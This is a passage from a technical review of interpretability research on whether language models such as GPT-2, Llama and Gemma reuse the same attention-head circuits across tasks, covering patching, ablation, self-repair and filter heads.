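where $m$ is the performance of the whole network, $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is its performance with everything corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the network's behaviour on the task. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

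Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found on one task works on prompts from another. High cross-task faithfulness is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than finding that the same ablation impairs both tasks, because components that only support the network's general operation would not be enough to produce a specific answer such as "blue".

Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared this score with overlap on nine tasks in GPT-2 small. The two measures correlated strongly (0.86), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common cannot do each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was much less informative. For example, the circuits for naming the country of a given capital and naming the category of a given word (such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category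 task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it. A large enough circuit could do well on both tasks by containing a separate mechanism for each.

Hanna and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that a high score can also result from leaving out components that oppose the right answer in the second task. A low score is ambiguous too, because selection is often only one step in a task. The list circuit might select the cup correctly but lack the heads that look up its colour.

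### Transferring an internal state

Activation patching can isolate the selection step. The researcher copies the shared heads' activations from a run on one task into a run on the other, then checks whether the answer changes as it should if the tasks share a mechanism.

For example, suppose one prompt lists "scarf, peach, bus, drum" and asks for the item of clothing, while a second describes a red pen, a blue cup and a green hat and asks for the colour of the cup. If the shared heads carry the selection condition in both tasks, inserting their state from the first prompt into the network's run on the second should make it select the hat and answer "green". Like "plum" in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, "green" is not the right answer to either prompt.

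The table gives invented results for two networks that both have the 12-head overlap described above. The other four tasks, such as addition, do not require selection.

| Invented result | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the list and colour circuits | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Drop in list accuracy after ablating the list circuit | 60 points | 60 points |
| Drop after ablating the colour circuit | 52 points | 57 points |
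| Mean drop after ablating the circuits of the four other tasks | 6 points | 55 points |
| Drop after ablating 20 random heads | 4 points | 4 points |
| Specificity gap for lists | 44.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Answer changes to "green" after patching | 70% of prompts | 2% of prompts |

Network 1 probably has a shared mechanism for selection in the colour and list tasks. The list task depends on the colour circuit but hardly on the circuits of unrelated tasks, and a condition from one of the two selection tasks works in the other. In Network 2, every task's circuit is about equally important for the list task, which suggests that the shared heads do something all six tasks need. The overlap is therefore not evidence that Network 2 has a single mechanism for selection, though it may still have one.

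If ablation gave the results of Network 1 but patching failed, the same heads might do different work in the two tasks, or the same work on states in different formats. For example, the states might represent a category in one task and the name of an object in the other. Before interpreting a failed patch, the researcher should check that the same patch works between two list prompts and between two colour prompts. If it does not, the patch may be too weak to change anything.

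Researchers sometimes use "transfer" for the weaker result that heads found on one task also matter in another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which the small language model Pythia-410M was given long strings of the symbols B and C. Li and colleagues looked for heads through which the number of Bs affected the model's preference between two answers. They scored removal (how much ablating the heads reduces the effect) separately from recovery (how closely patching in the heads' average output from the opposite condition reproduces the effect). Ablation alone might merely disrupt the network, while patching might change the answer even if other components could maintain the effect without those heads.

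Li, Khargonekar and Shen then gave the model sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads that they had chosen using only the symbol task reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The same heads evidently matter in both tasks. However, they patched heads in the language task with outputs from other language prompts, so they did not test whether outputs from the symbol task would work there.

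### Alignment with a common algorithm

A successful transfer shows that two tasks can use the same state at one point. Causal abstraction, the condition introduced earlier for when a simple model describes a network, can test a whole sequence of steps. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and makes corresponding changes to both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of changes after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

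$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after patching $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when their outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a network with hand-written weights. The network compares two pairs of inputs, as in the earlier example, but here the inputs are shapes. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, it outputs "false", because only the first pair matches. The researchers then set the four neurons that represent the second pair to the values they have when that pair is two triangles. The algorithm predicts that this will change the output to "true", and it does. The network matches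 the algorithm on every intervention of this kind, as expected, because the researchers built it to run that algorithm.

To compare a list task with a coloured-objects task, a researcher could write one algorithm for both, with one variable for the condition and another for the selected item. The researcher would use list prompts to find the parts of the network that correspond to these variables, then test the same parts on colour prompts without adjusting them. Some of the tests should insert a state recorded during one task into the network while it performs the other. Otherwise, two separate mechanisms could each match the algorithm on their own task.

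A match between a network and an algorithm means little unless the map between them is restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm perfectly to any network. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper on computational explanation discussed earlier, explain that the conditions are roughly that the network gives the right outputs, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses almost no information between layers. In practice too, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that flexible maps reached near-perfect accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights. These maps also worked on new test data, so testing a map on held-out prompts is not enough of a safeguard.

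One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the network's representations but cannot perform much of the computation themselves. This is reasonable if the network represents the relevant information linearly, but it could miss a mechanism that uses nonlinear representations. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network also helps. If accuracy is just as high there, the map is probably performing the computation itself.

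### Learning speed

All the tests so far look for parts of a network that correspond to parts of a mechanism or an algorithm. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, instead proposes identifying the algorithm by how quickly the network learns related tasks. A network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and then add two, or add one and then double the result. Because $2x+2$ and $2(x+1)$ are equal for every $x$, comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these algorithms.

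The algorithms $2x+2$ and $2(x+1)$ differ in how much they have to change to compute something else. A network that computes $2x+2$ can switch to $4x+2$ by changing only the multiplier, but one that computes $2(x+1)$ has to change both of its numbers, to reach $4(x+\tfrac{1}{2})$. Switching to $4x+4$ takes one change from $2(x+1)$ and two from $2x+2$. Morrison trained two small networks on the original task from different starting weights and then retrained them on functions of both kinds. One learned functions like $4x+4$ faster and the other learned functions like $4x+2$ faster, which suggests that they had learned different algorithms.

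Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) report in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* that standard comparisons of the networks' weights and internal activity did not reveal this difference. They found a similar contrast among networks that classify pictures of ellipses. Some seemed to detect area and circularity separately, while others used detectors that combined the two.

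These conclusions are hard to check because nobody knows independently which algorithm each network uses. Morrison avoids the problem by defining the algorithm a network implements in terms of its pattern of learning speeds. Morrison accepts that the algorithm then depends partly on the learning rule. Two networks with identical weights could therefore implement different algorithms because their trainers would update them differently.

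Morrison's experiments compare networks on one task. To compare two tasks in one network, a researcher might retrain it to select everything in a list *except* the named category, then measure how quickly it learns the same reversal for coloured objects. Fast learning would be some evidence of a shared mechanism, though the network might also learn faster because it had already learned what "except" requires in the answer.

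### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation is informative only if we know how the rest of the network reacts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

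In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which some researchers had suspected as the cause.

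A simplified model shows how a component can be active and yet appear irrelevant. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input and the component $x$ normally equals $u$. Suppose that a backup responds only when the component fails:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output is $u$ whether or not the researcher sets $x$ to zero, so the total effect of the ablation is nil.

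Self-repair can make a shared mechanism look separate. If the 12 shared heads in the invented network have backups for lists but not for colours, ablating them will damage only the colour task. Researchers cannot correct for this with a fixed percentage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models, but its strength varied widely from prompt to prompt, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

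A better solution is to ablate the backups as well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for them by measuring how much the effect of ablating a component $u$ grows once a set $S$ of main components is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact network, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from ablating it after removing $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The main example is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three attention heads normally promote the right name. Ablating all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because other heads compensated. Ablating the three heads together with eight known backups had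 1.9 times the effect of ablating each head separately and adding up the results.

Gong and colleagues' score separated the eight backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the score's accuracy fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not just to any disturbance.

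Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything takes over at all. On their account, some components oppose the main ones all the time, and ablating the main components merely removes what they were opposing. The researchers studied true-or-false questions in four language models and adjusted the signal of one or two key neurons in steps. At dose $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at $-1$ it is what it would be for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ then follows a straight line:

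$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component works against the main signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. A dormant backup should instead stay flat and then switch on. The share of negative slopes may not be typical, because the researchers had picked units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity.

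Whichever account is right, a small effect of ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, tasks are also harder to compare, because setting a component to zero or to its average is a different dose on different prompts. The same ablation might therefore remove most of the signal in one task and little of it in another. Swapping activations between paired prompts, in steps, makes the doses comparable.

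### Other sources of false results

Some components appear in nearly every circuit, whatever the task. Across ten tasks in five language models, Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and they called these blocks a "backbone" running through all the layers. Li and Subramani found large overlaps between tasks as different as addition and science questions, and cautioned against inferring a shared algorithm from shared components. To account for this, one can include several unrelated tasks, set aside the components that all of them use, and check how much overlap remains. Random sets of components used for comparison should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, preferably from the same layers.

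Two tasks can also share a way of answering. "Peach" and "blue" are both single words copied from the prompt, so the shared heads might copy the word without helping to choose it. The study of symbols and reports has a similar weakness. Li, Khargonekar and Shen chose the eight heads on prompts with yes-or-no answers, and the language task also required "yes" or "no". Random heads from the same layers are not a sufficient control, because few of them would help produce those words. To address this in the symbol task, Li and colleagues repeated their procedure with seven pairs of answers, including "true" and "false" and the digits 1 and 0.

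For lists and coloured objects, a researcher could add a task with the same kind of answer but no selection, such as repeating the only word in the prompt. Heads that matter just as much in that task probably help produce the answer. The researcher could also ask for the fruit's position in the list instead of its name. A head that selects the fruit should still matter.

The method used to find circuits can affect the result more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani applied two automated methods to the same tasks and models. Both methods estimate the importance of all components at once instead of patching them one by one. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. Using a different method for each task could therefore produce separate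 circuits even if the tasks share a mechanism. Researchers should use one method for both tasks, then repeat the whole comparison with another. It also helps to find a circuit twice from different prompts for the same task, since circuits for two tasks can hardly be expected to overlap more than two circuits for the same task do.

The result also depends on the type of ablation. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and that even recording these large values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting such neurons to zero may damage every task, whatever the neurons do. Replacing their activations with those from a similar prompt avoids this problem.

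Finally, a test may find no difference between the mechanisms for two tasks because it cannot detect one. Researchers can check this by applying the test to a network built or trained to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. If the test finds no difference there either, then finding none in an ordinary language model is little evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

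## Do language models select by promoting the right item or by suppressing the wrong ones?

The task with coloured objects comes from the study that began this line of work, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). In it, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared the task with one about people's names. They found that GPT-2 Medium, an early language model with 384 attention heads, used mostly the same heads for both tasks, but the heads that determine which word the model copies were different and worked in opposite ways.

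### Names and colours

The names task is called indirect object identification. A typical prompt, slightly shortened, is "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", which should continue with "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 test prompts. In the other task, Colored Objects, a typical prompt has a solved example with other objects, then a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then a question about the pencil's colour. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among them.

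The researchers traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change travel along only one route. They took a head's output from a variant of the prompt, such as one in which Matthew gives the ring, and inserted it while holding later heads at their original values, so that the change could reach the logits without acting through other heads. After finding the heads with the largest direct effects, they looked for earlier heads that influenced them, working backwards through the network.

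Both circuits begin by detecting a repeated word ("Robert" in one prompt and "pencil" in the other). Duplicate-token heads attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, and induction heads attend to whatever followed that occurrence. Both circuits end with mover heads, which attend from the last token to the possible answers and raise the logit of whatever they attend to. Heads 15.14 (layer 15, head 14) and 16.15 are important movers in both tasks.

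The circuits differ in how they control where the mover heads attend. In the names task, three inhibition heads use the repetition of "Robert" to change the mover heads' queries, so that the mover heads attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew". A negative mover head, 19.1, which has the largest direct effect of any head in this task, also attends to the second "Robert" and directly lowers the logit for "Robert".

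In the colours task, three content-gatherer heads attend from the last token to the question, especially to "pencil". They too change the mover heads' queries, but they draw attention towards the right answer. Blocking these heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing, while doing the same to three random heads from those layers left it at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the word "color" alone did not lower accuracy, so the important information was the object's name.

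| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Steer the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads steer them towards "blue" |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |
| Lower a wrong answer's logit directly | Negative mover head | Almost no effect |

The two circuits contain 32 different heads and share 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78. The other seven are the three inhibition heads, the negative mover head and the three content gatherers. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share only about two. High overlap is also not typical of this model. Its circuit for completing a range of years, as in "from the year 1732 to the year 17", shared only four of its 18 components with the colours circuit.

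### The repair experiment

The inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but they did not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with ones from another prompt increased the right answer's lead by 1–3%. The negative mover head was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt.

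The researchers therefore made these four heads behave as they do in the names task, by forcing each one to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours, here "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, without any new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and on average they contributed about three times as much to the right answer's lead as before.

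This shows that the mover heads respond to inhibition of colours much as they do to inhibition of names. If the inhibition signal worked only for names, adjusting the inhibition heads would have achieved little. The result for the negative mover head is less informative. That head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong answers could improve accuracy even if the mover heads did not respond.

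The experiment does not show that GPT-2 Medium normally selects colours by inhibition, since the inhibition heads were slightly harmful before the repair. It also leaves open how the model could work out which colours to inhibit, because the researchers used the right answer to decide this themselves. They suspect that the model cannot do it alone because information about the object in question may arrive too late, as the content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

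Repairing a behaviour can also reveal less about a component than it seems to. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head in a Qwen model that matters for arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the head's normal activation repaired 82% of the damage from an ablation. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely, but an activation from another subtraction prompt did so slightly more. The experiments therefore showed that the head was needed but gave no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

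### One circuit or two ways of steering?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick see a general circuit for choosing among alternatives. In both tasks, a repeated word determines where the mover heads attend. The repair suggests that inhibition and copying work as a unit on different kinds of content.

The same data also fit a more modest conclusion, that the model has one copying step and two ways of steering it. If selection means making one item rather than another affect the output, it depends mainly on the middle of the circuit, where the two tasks use different heads. Many of the shared heads only copy, and some copy even when there is nothing to choose between. For example, four of the seven mover heads in the model's circuit for completing "The capital of France is" also belong to the names and colours circuits.

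It is less clear whether the two ways of steering are different in kind. Suppose a mover head gives the right item the score $s_r$ and every other token $w$ the score $s_w$. Its attention to the right item is

$$A_r = \frac{e^{s_r}}{e^{s_r} + \sum_w e^{s_w}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_w e^{s_w - s_r}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter, so raising $s_r$ has the same effect as lowering every $s_w$ by the same amount. The two circuits differ instead in the information they start from, which is an item to exclude in one and a clue to the correct item in the other.

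Bechtel and Mundale's objection about grain also applies here. On a finer description, one circuit rules out the repeated name and the other finds the colour of the named object, so they may not be two ways of performing the same function.

The two tasks also shared fewer of their most important heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. Several of the heads from the names task in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the colours task, but they were no longer among the most important. GPT-2 XL may therefore have something closer to Endress's copies, with different heads doing the same kind of work.

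### What the inhibition signal carries

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied the inhibition signal more closely in GPT-2 Small. They combined each head's value and output transformations into one matrix and split it into simple components:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, with strength $s_i$. In each inhibition head, one of the 64 components matched the part of a mover head that determines its attention particularly well. Removing that component alone usually weakened the inhibition by 7–14%.

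The researchers then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along that component's direction. A vector pointing one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and one pointing the other way made it avoid the second. This worked whatever the names were, even though the inserted vector contained no information from the prompt. The signal therefore seems to be mainly about position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a second signal in these heads, which carries the identity of the repeated name. In a regression that predicts the model's preference between the names, position has a weight of 2.31 and identity 0.99.

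With only two names, avoiding the first is the same as choosing the second, so Merullo and colleagues devised a task with more options. Each Laundry List prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing object. The researchers could direct the mover head to an object at a chosen position by adjusting three inhibition components together. Setting these components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. With nine or ten, the settings for different positions began to fragment, which may help explain why the model struggles with long lists.

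The researchers supplied the answer, as in the repair experiment. But the result blurs the contrast between promotion and suppression, since heads known for steering attention away from an item can also steer it towards one.

The inhibition heads are active in ordinary web text as well as in artificial tasks. In lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to earlier items that the writer is unlikely to repeat. Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition head in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

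The same mover head in GPT-2 Small may also receive a positive signal. Its attention depends partly on head 8.3, which attends to words that could plausibly come next. For example, head 8.3 attends to "pork" much more after "eating" than after "drinking". Slightly strengthening head 8.3's signal increased the mover head's attention to such words on average, but the effect varied from text to text, so the evidence for this positive route is much weaker than the evidence for inhibition.

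### Suppression in other tasks

GPT-2 Medium also uses suppression to complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found that some heads favour "B" because "All A are B" appears earlier in the prompt. Induction heads detect that "B" occurs twice, and head 11.10 then suppresses information about "B" at the position of "C". Later mover heads copy "C" from that position.

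Two of those mover heads, 14.14 and 15.14, also copy names, and head 19.1 again works against the wrong answer. But head 11.10, which is not one of the three inhibition heads, changes the information that the mover heads copy, whereas the inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend. The same model thus seems to steer overlapping sets of copying heads in at least three ways. Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in larger Pythia models and a Llama model, while two Qwen models applied the suppression at the last token.

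Some heads suppress words without selecting the right one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which works against copying earlier words. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined this head and others using prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask for the same fact. The heads that favoured the true answer attended mainly to the false one and lowered its logit.

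These heads suppress copying in general rather than detecting falsehoods, so they help only when the word in the prompt is wrong. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of strengthening two such heads' attention to the stated answer. When the prompt stated a false answer, a tenfold increase raised the number of true answers in GPT-2 from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But with the same increase, the model repeated a true answer from the prompt less than 70% of the time.

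Campregher and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the subject matter, especially in the larger model they studied, Pythia-6.9B. One of its heads favours the false statement when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. The head appears to have almost no effect when averaged over all prompts.

Other heads promote the wrong item, and switching them off can improve selection. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely answer. They searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the lead of "Beijing", and repeated the search for 19 types of relation, including parts of objects and categories of animals.

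The sets shared a core of heads. Removing heads found on a mixture of all the relations restored 1.46 times the lead that the distracting sentence had removed, compared with 1.40 for heads found on the same relation as the test. Sets found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and they worked better on related relations than on unrelated ones. Both scores are above 1, so the model preferred the right answer by more than it did without any distraction. Removing the heads must therefore do more than cancel the effect of the distracting sentence.

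### Irrelevant information about a single item

Selection can also mean choosing among the properties of one item. Given "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the user wants "Male". Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, propose that solved examples in the prompt help by removing information about the other properties. To test whether removal could be enough, they gave a model no examples and instead inserted a filter trained to produce the right answers. Filters that kept only 0.7% of the dimensions in the model's internal state raised accuracy from near zero to a high level on classification tasks.

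They then looked for heads that do something similar when the prompt does contain examples, and called them denoising heads. Few of these were also induction heads, which can copy a label from the examples. The difference was clearest when the right label did not appear in any example, so the model could not copy it. In the smallest Llama model they tested, ablating the denoising heads reduced accuracy on such prompts from 14.5% to 1.1%, while ablating the same number of random heads reduced it to 10.7%.

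A few denoising heads served several tasks, but most were specific to one dataset. The filter did not help the model name a country's capital, and Cho and colleagues argue that this is because each country has a different capital. The model has to preserve which country the prompt named, whereas in a classification task it can discard most of what distinguishes one input from another.

### Interference after attention has found the item

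Attending to the right item may not be enough to select it. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this in 15 models with the N-back task, in which a model reads a series of letters and reports whether each matches the one $N$ places earlier. When models missed a match, their most important attention heads had usually attended to the right letter. When they reported a false match, the heads had usually attended to a matching letter in a neighbouring position, but the models' internal states still contained the information that the position was wrong.

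Gong found that sharpening the attention of the three most important heads typically improved $d'$, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, by only 0.03 to 0.05. Removing half of the information about the identity of every earlier letter except the right one improved $d'$ by a median of 0.60, and it helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect.

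Gong's experiment shows that the wrong letters still affect the answer after attention has found the right one, probably because many other heads pass on information about them. It does not show that models can remove the wrong letters unaided, because Gong had to know the right letter to keep it. Larger models depended less on any ten heads, but they gained more from the removal of irrelevant letters. In the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, removing them raised $d'$ from 1.60 to 3.38 for letters three places back, well above the model's unaided score of 2.42 for letters two places back.

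## Does one set of attention heads filter lists in every task?

GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same heads for names and colours but controls them differently. That comparison covers two tasks in an early model. Sharma and colleagues' study of filter heads covers six tasks in Llama-70B, each with a list and a condition such as "is a fruit". Four are selection tasks, in which the model has to name the one item that meets the condition, give that item's letter in a multiple-choice list, name the first of several matching items, or name the last. In the other two, it has to count the matching items or say whether there are any.

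A small set of heads in the middle layers does most of the filtering in the four selection tasks when the question follows the list. Counting, checking for a match, and handling prompts that put the question first seem to depend on other mechanisms as well.

### How a filter head selects an item

A filter head compares a condition with a list of items. Its query at the last token of the prompt encodes the condition, and its keys encode what each item is. The query for "is a fruit" has a large dot product with the key of any fruit, so the head attends to that item. This explains the patching result described earlier, in which a query saved from a search for a fruit made the heads attend to "plum" during a search for a vehicle.

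The saved query might encode "peach", the answer to the first prompt, and the model might then choose "plum" only because it is more similar to "peach" than "truck" is. To test this, Sharma and colleagues saved queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list did not contain one. These queries still made the model choose the fruit in the new list in 80% of cases, compared with 86% for ordinary queries, so the heads do not need a fruit in the first list.

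Adding two queries combines their conditions. Because

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1\cdot k + q_2\cdot k,$$

an item that fits either condition should score well. The researchers added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" and inserted the sum into a prompt about something else. In 65% of cases, the model chose the only item in the list that was a fruit or a vehicle.

Another experiment tested the keys. Suppose the list is "lamp, truck, plum, sock" and the researcher inserts the query for "fruit", so that the heads attend to "plum". The researcher then swaps the keys of "plum" and "sock". If the keys encode what each item is, the heads should now attend to "sock", because its position has the key of a fruit. The model ranked the equivalent of "sock" above every other item in 78.3% of 552 prompts. The swap did not change the values, so the heads found the item by its key and then passed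 on the value at that position.

### Finding the heads

A head can attend to the right item without affecting the answer, so attention patterns are not enough to identify filter heads. Patching heads one at a time also misses most of them. Patched alone, head 35.19 raised the target item's logit by 3.5, the next-best head by 1.4, and most of the others by less than 0.2.

Sharma and colleagues instead searched for a group of heads that work together. They gave every head a switch, $\mathrm{mask}$, and set the head's query in the patched run to

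$$q = \mathrm{mask}\cdot q_{\text{src}} + (1-\mathrm{mask})\cdot q_{\text{dest}}$$

A switch set to 1 inserts the query from the source prompt, and a switch set to 0 keeps the head's own. The researchers then trained the switches on 1,024 examples to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{logit}(c_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c \neq c_{\text{targ}}}\mathrm{logit}(c) + \lambda \sum \mathrm{mask}$$

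where $\mathcal{C}$ is the list in the destination prompt and $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the item in it that meets the source prompt's condition. The first two terms reward switches that promote the target over the other items. The last term penalises every switch set to 1, which keeps the group small. For the task of naming one item, the search kept 79 of the model's 5,120 heads.

The study's main measure, called causality, is the share of prompts in which inserting the queries of all these heads makes the target the model's first choice from the list. The target is never the right answer to either prompt, and the researchers used only prompts that the unpatched model answered correctly.

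In some of the failures, the model chose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer, so the queries evidently carry some information about position too. Averaging the query over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised causality by 7 to 10 points, and the scores below include this correction.

### Conditions, languages and formats

The researchers found the 79 heads using only types of object, such as fruits and vehicles, then tested them on other conditions. They repeated the work in Google's Gemma-27B, finding heads in the same way.

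| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object ("find the fruit") | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession ("who is an actor?") | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme ("which word rhymes with glue?") | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The result for profession is good evidence of a shared mechanism, because the search for the heads used no examples about people. Random heads scored 0 in Llama-70B. Function-vector heads, which earlier work found to carry information about which task to perform, scored 0.002, although they lie in similar layers.

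The lower scores for nationality and landmarks may have more to do with recall than with filtering. A head cannot select the person from China if the vectors at "Jet Li" do not yet contain the actor's nationality. Beginning the prompt with an instruction to recall each person's nationality raised causality in Llama-70B from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670. Comparing whole tasks would have wrongly attributed at least part of this difference to the filter rather than the map step.

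The 79 heads are more clearly limited on rhyme. Llama-70B chose the right word in the rhyme prompts, so it must have had some way to find it, but inserting these heads' queries almost never changed its choice. Their attention patterns also failed in examples that involved counting letters or alphabetical order. The model may still filter sounds by the same kind of mechanism. A search on rhymes might find other heads that compare queries and keys in the same way but use information about sound. Those heads would be copies of the filter mechanism, in Endress's sense, and a search on object types would not be expected to find them.

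Changing the prompt's language or list format made little difference. In Gemma-27B, moving queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai gave a causality between 0.76 and 0.85 for every pair. A query from a Hindi prompt worked in a Thai one 84% of the time. Moving a query from a list on one line to a bulleted list gave 0.81. Llama-70B gave similar results, and causality was still about 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list. The smaller Llama-8B and Gemma-9B also have filter heads, though theirs transferred slightly less well between tasks.

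The heads may also be useful outside lists. Sharma and colleagues split short texts into lines, asked which statements were false, and found that the heads attended to the ends of the false statements, such as one that credited Carl Sagan with *The God Delusion*. This evidence is weaker than the patching results because it consists of attention patterns in a few examples.

### Counting and checking for a match

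The researchers next ablated the heads by blocking the information the last token receives through them, except from the marker at the start of the prompt. They searched for heads separately for each task, so the number of heads varies by task. The intact model answered all of these prompts correctly.

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
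| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter (multiple choice) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

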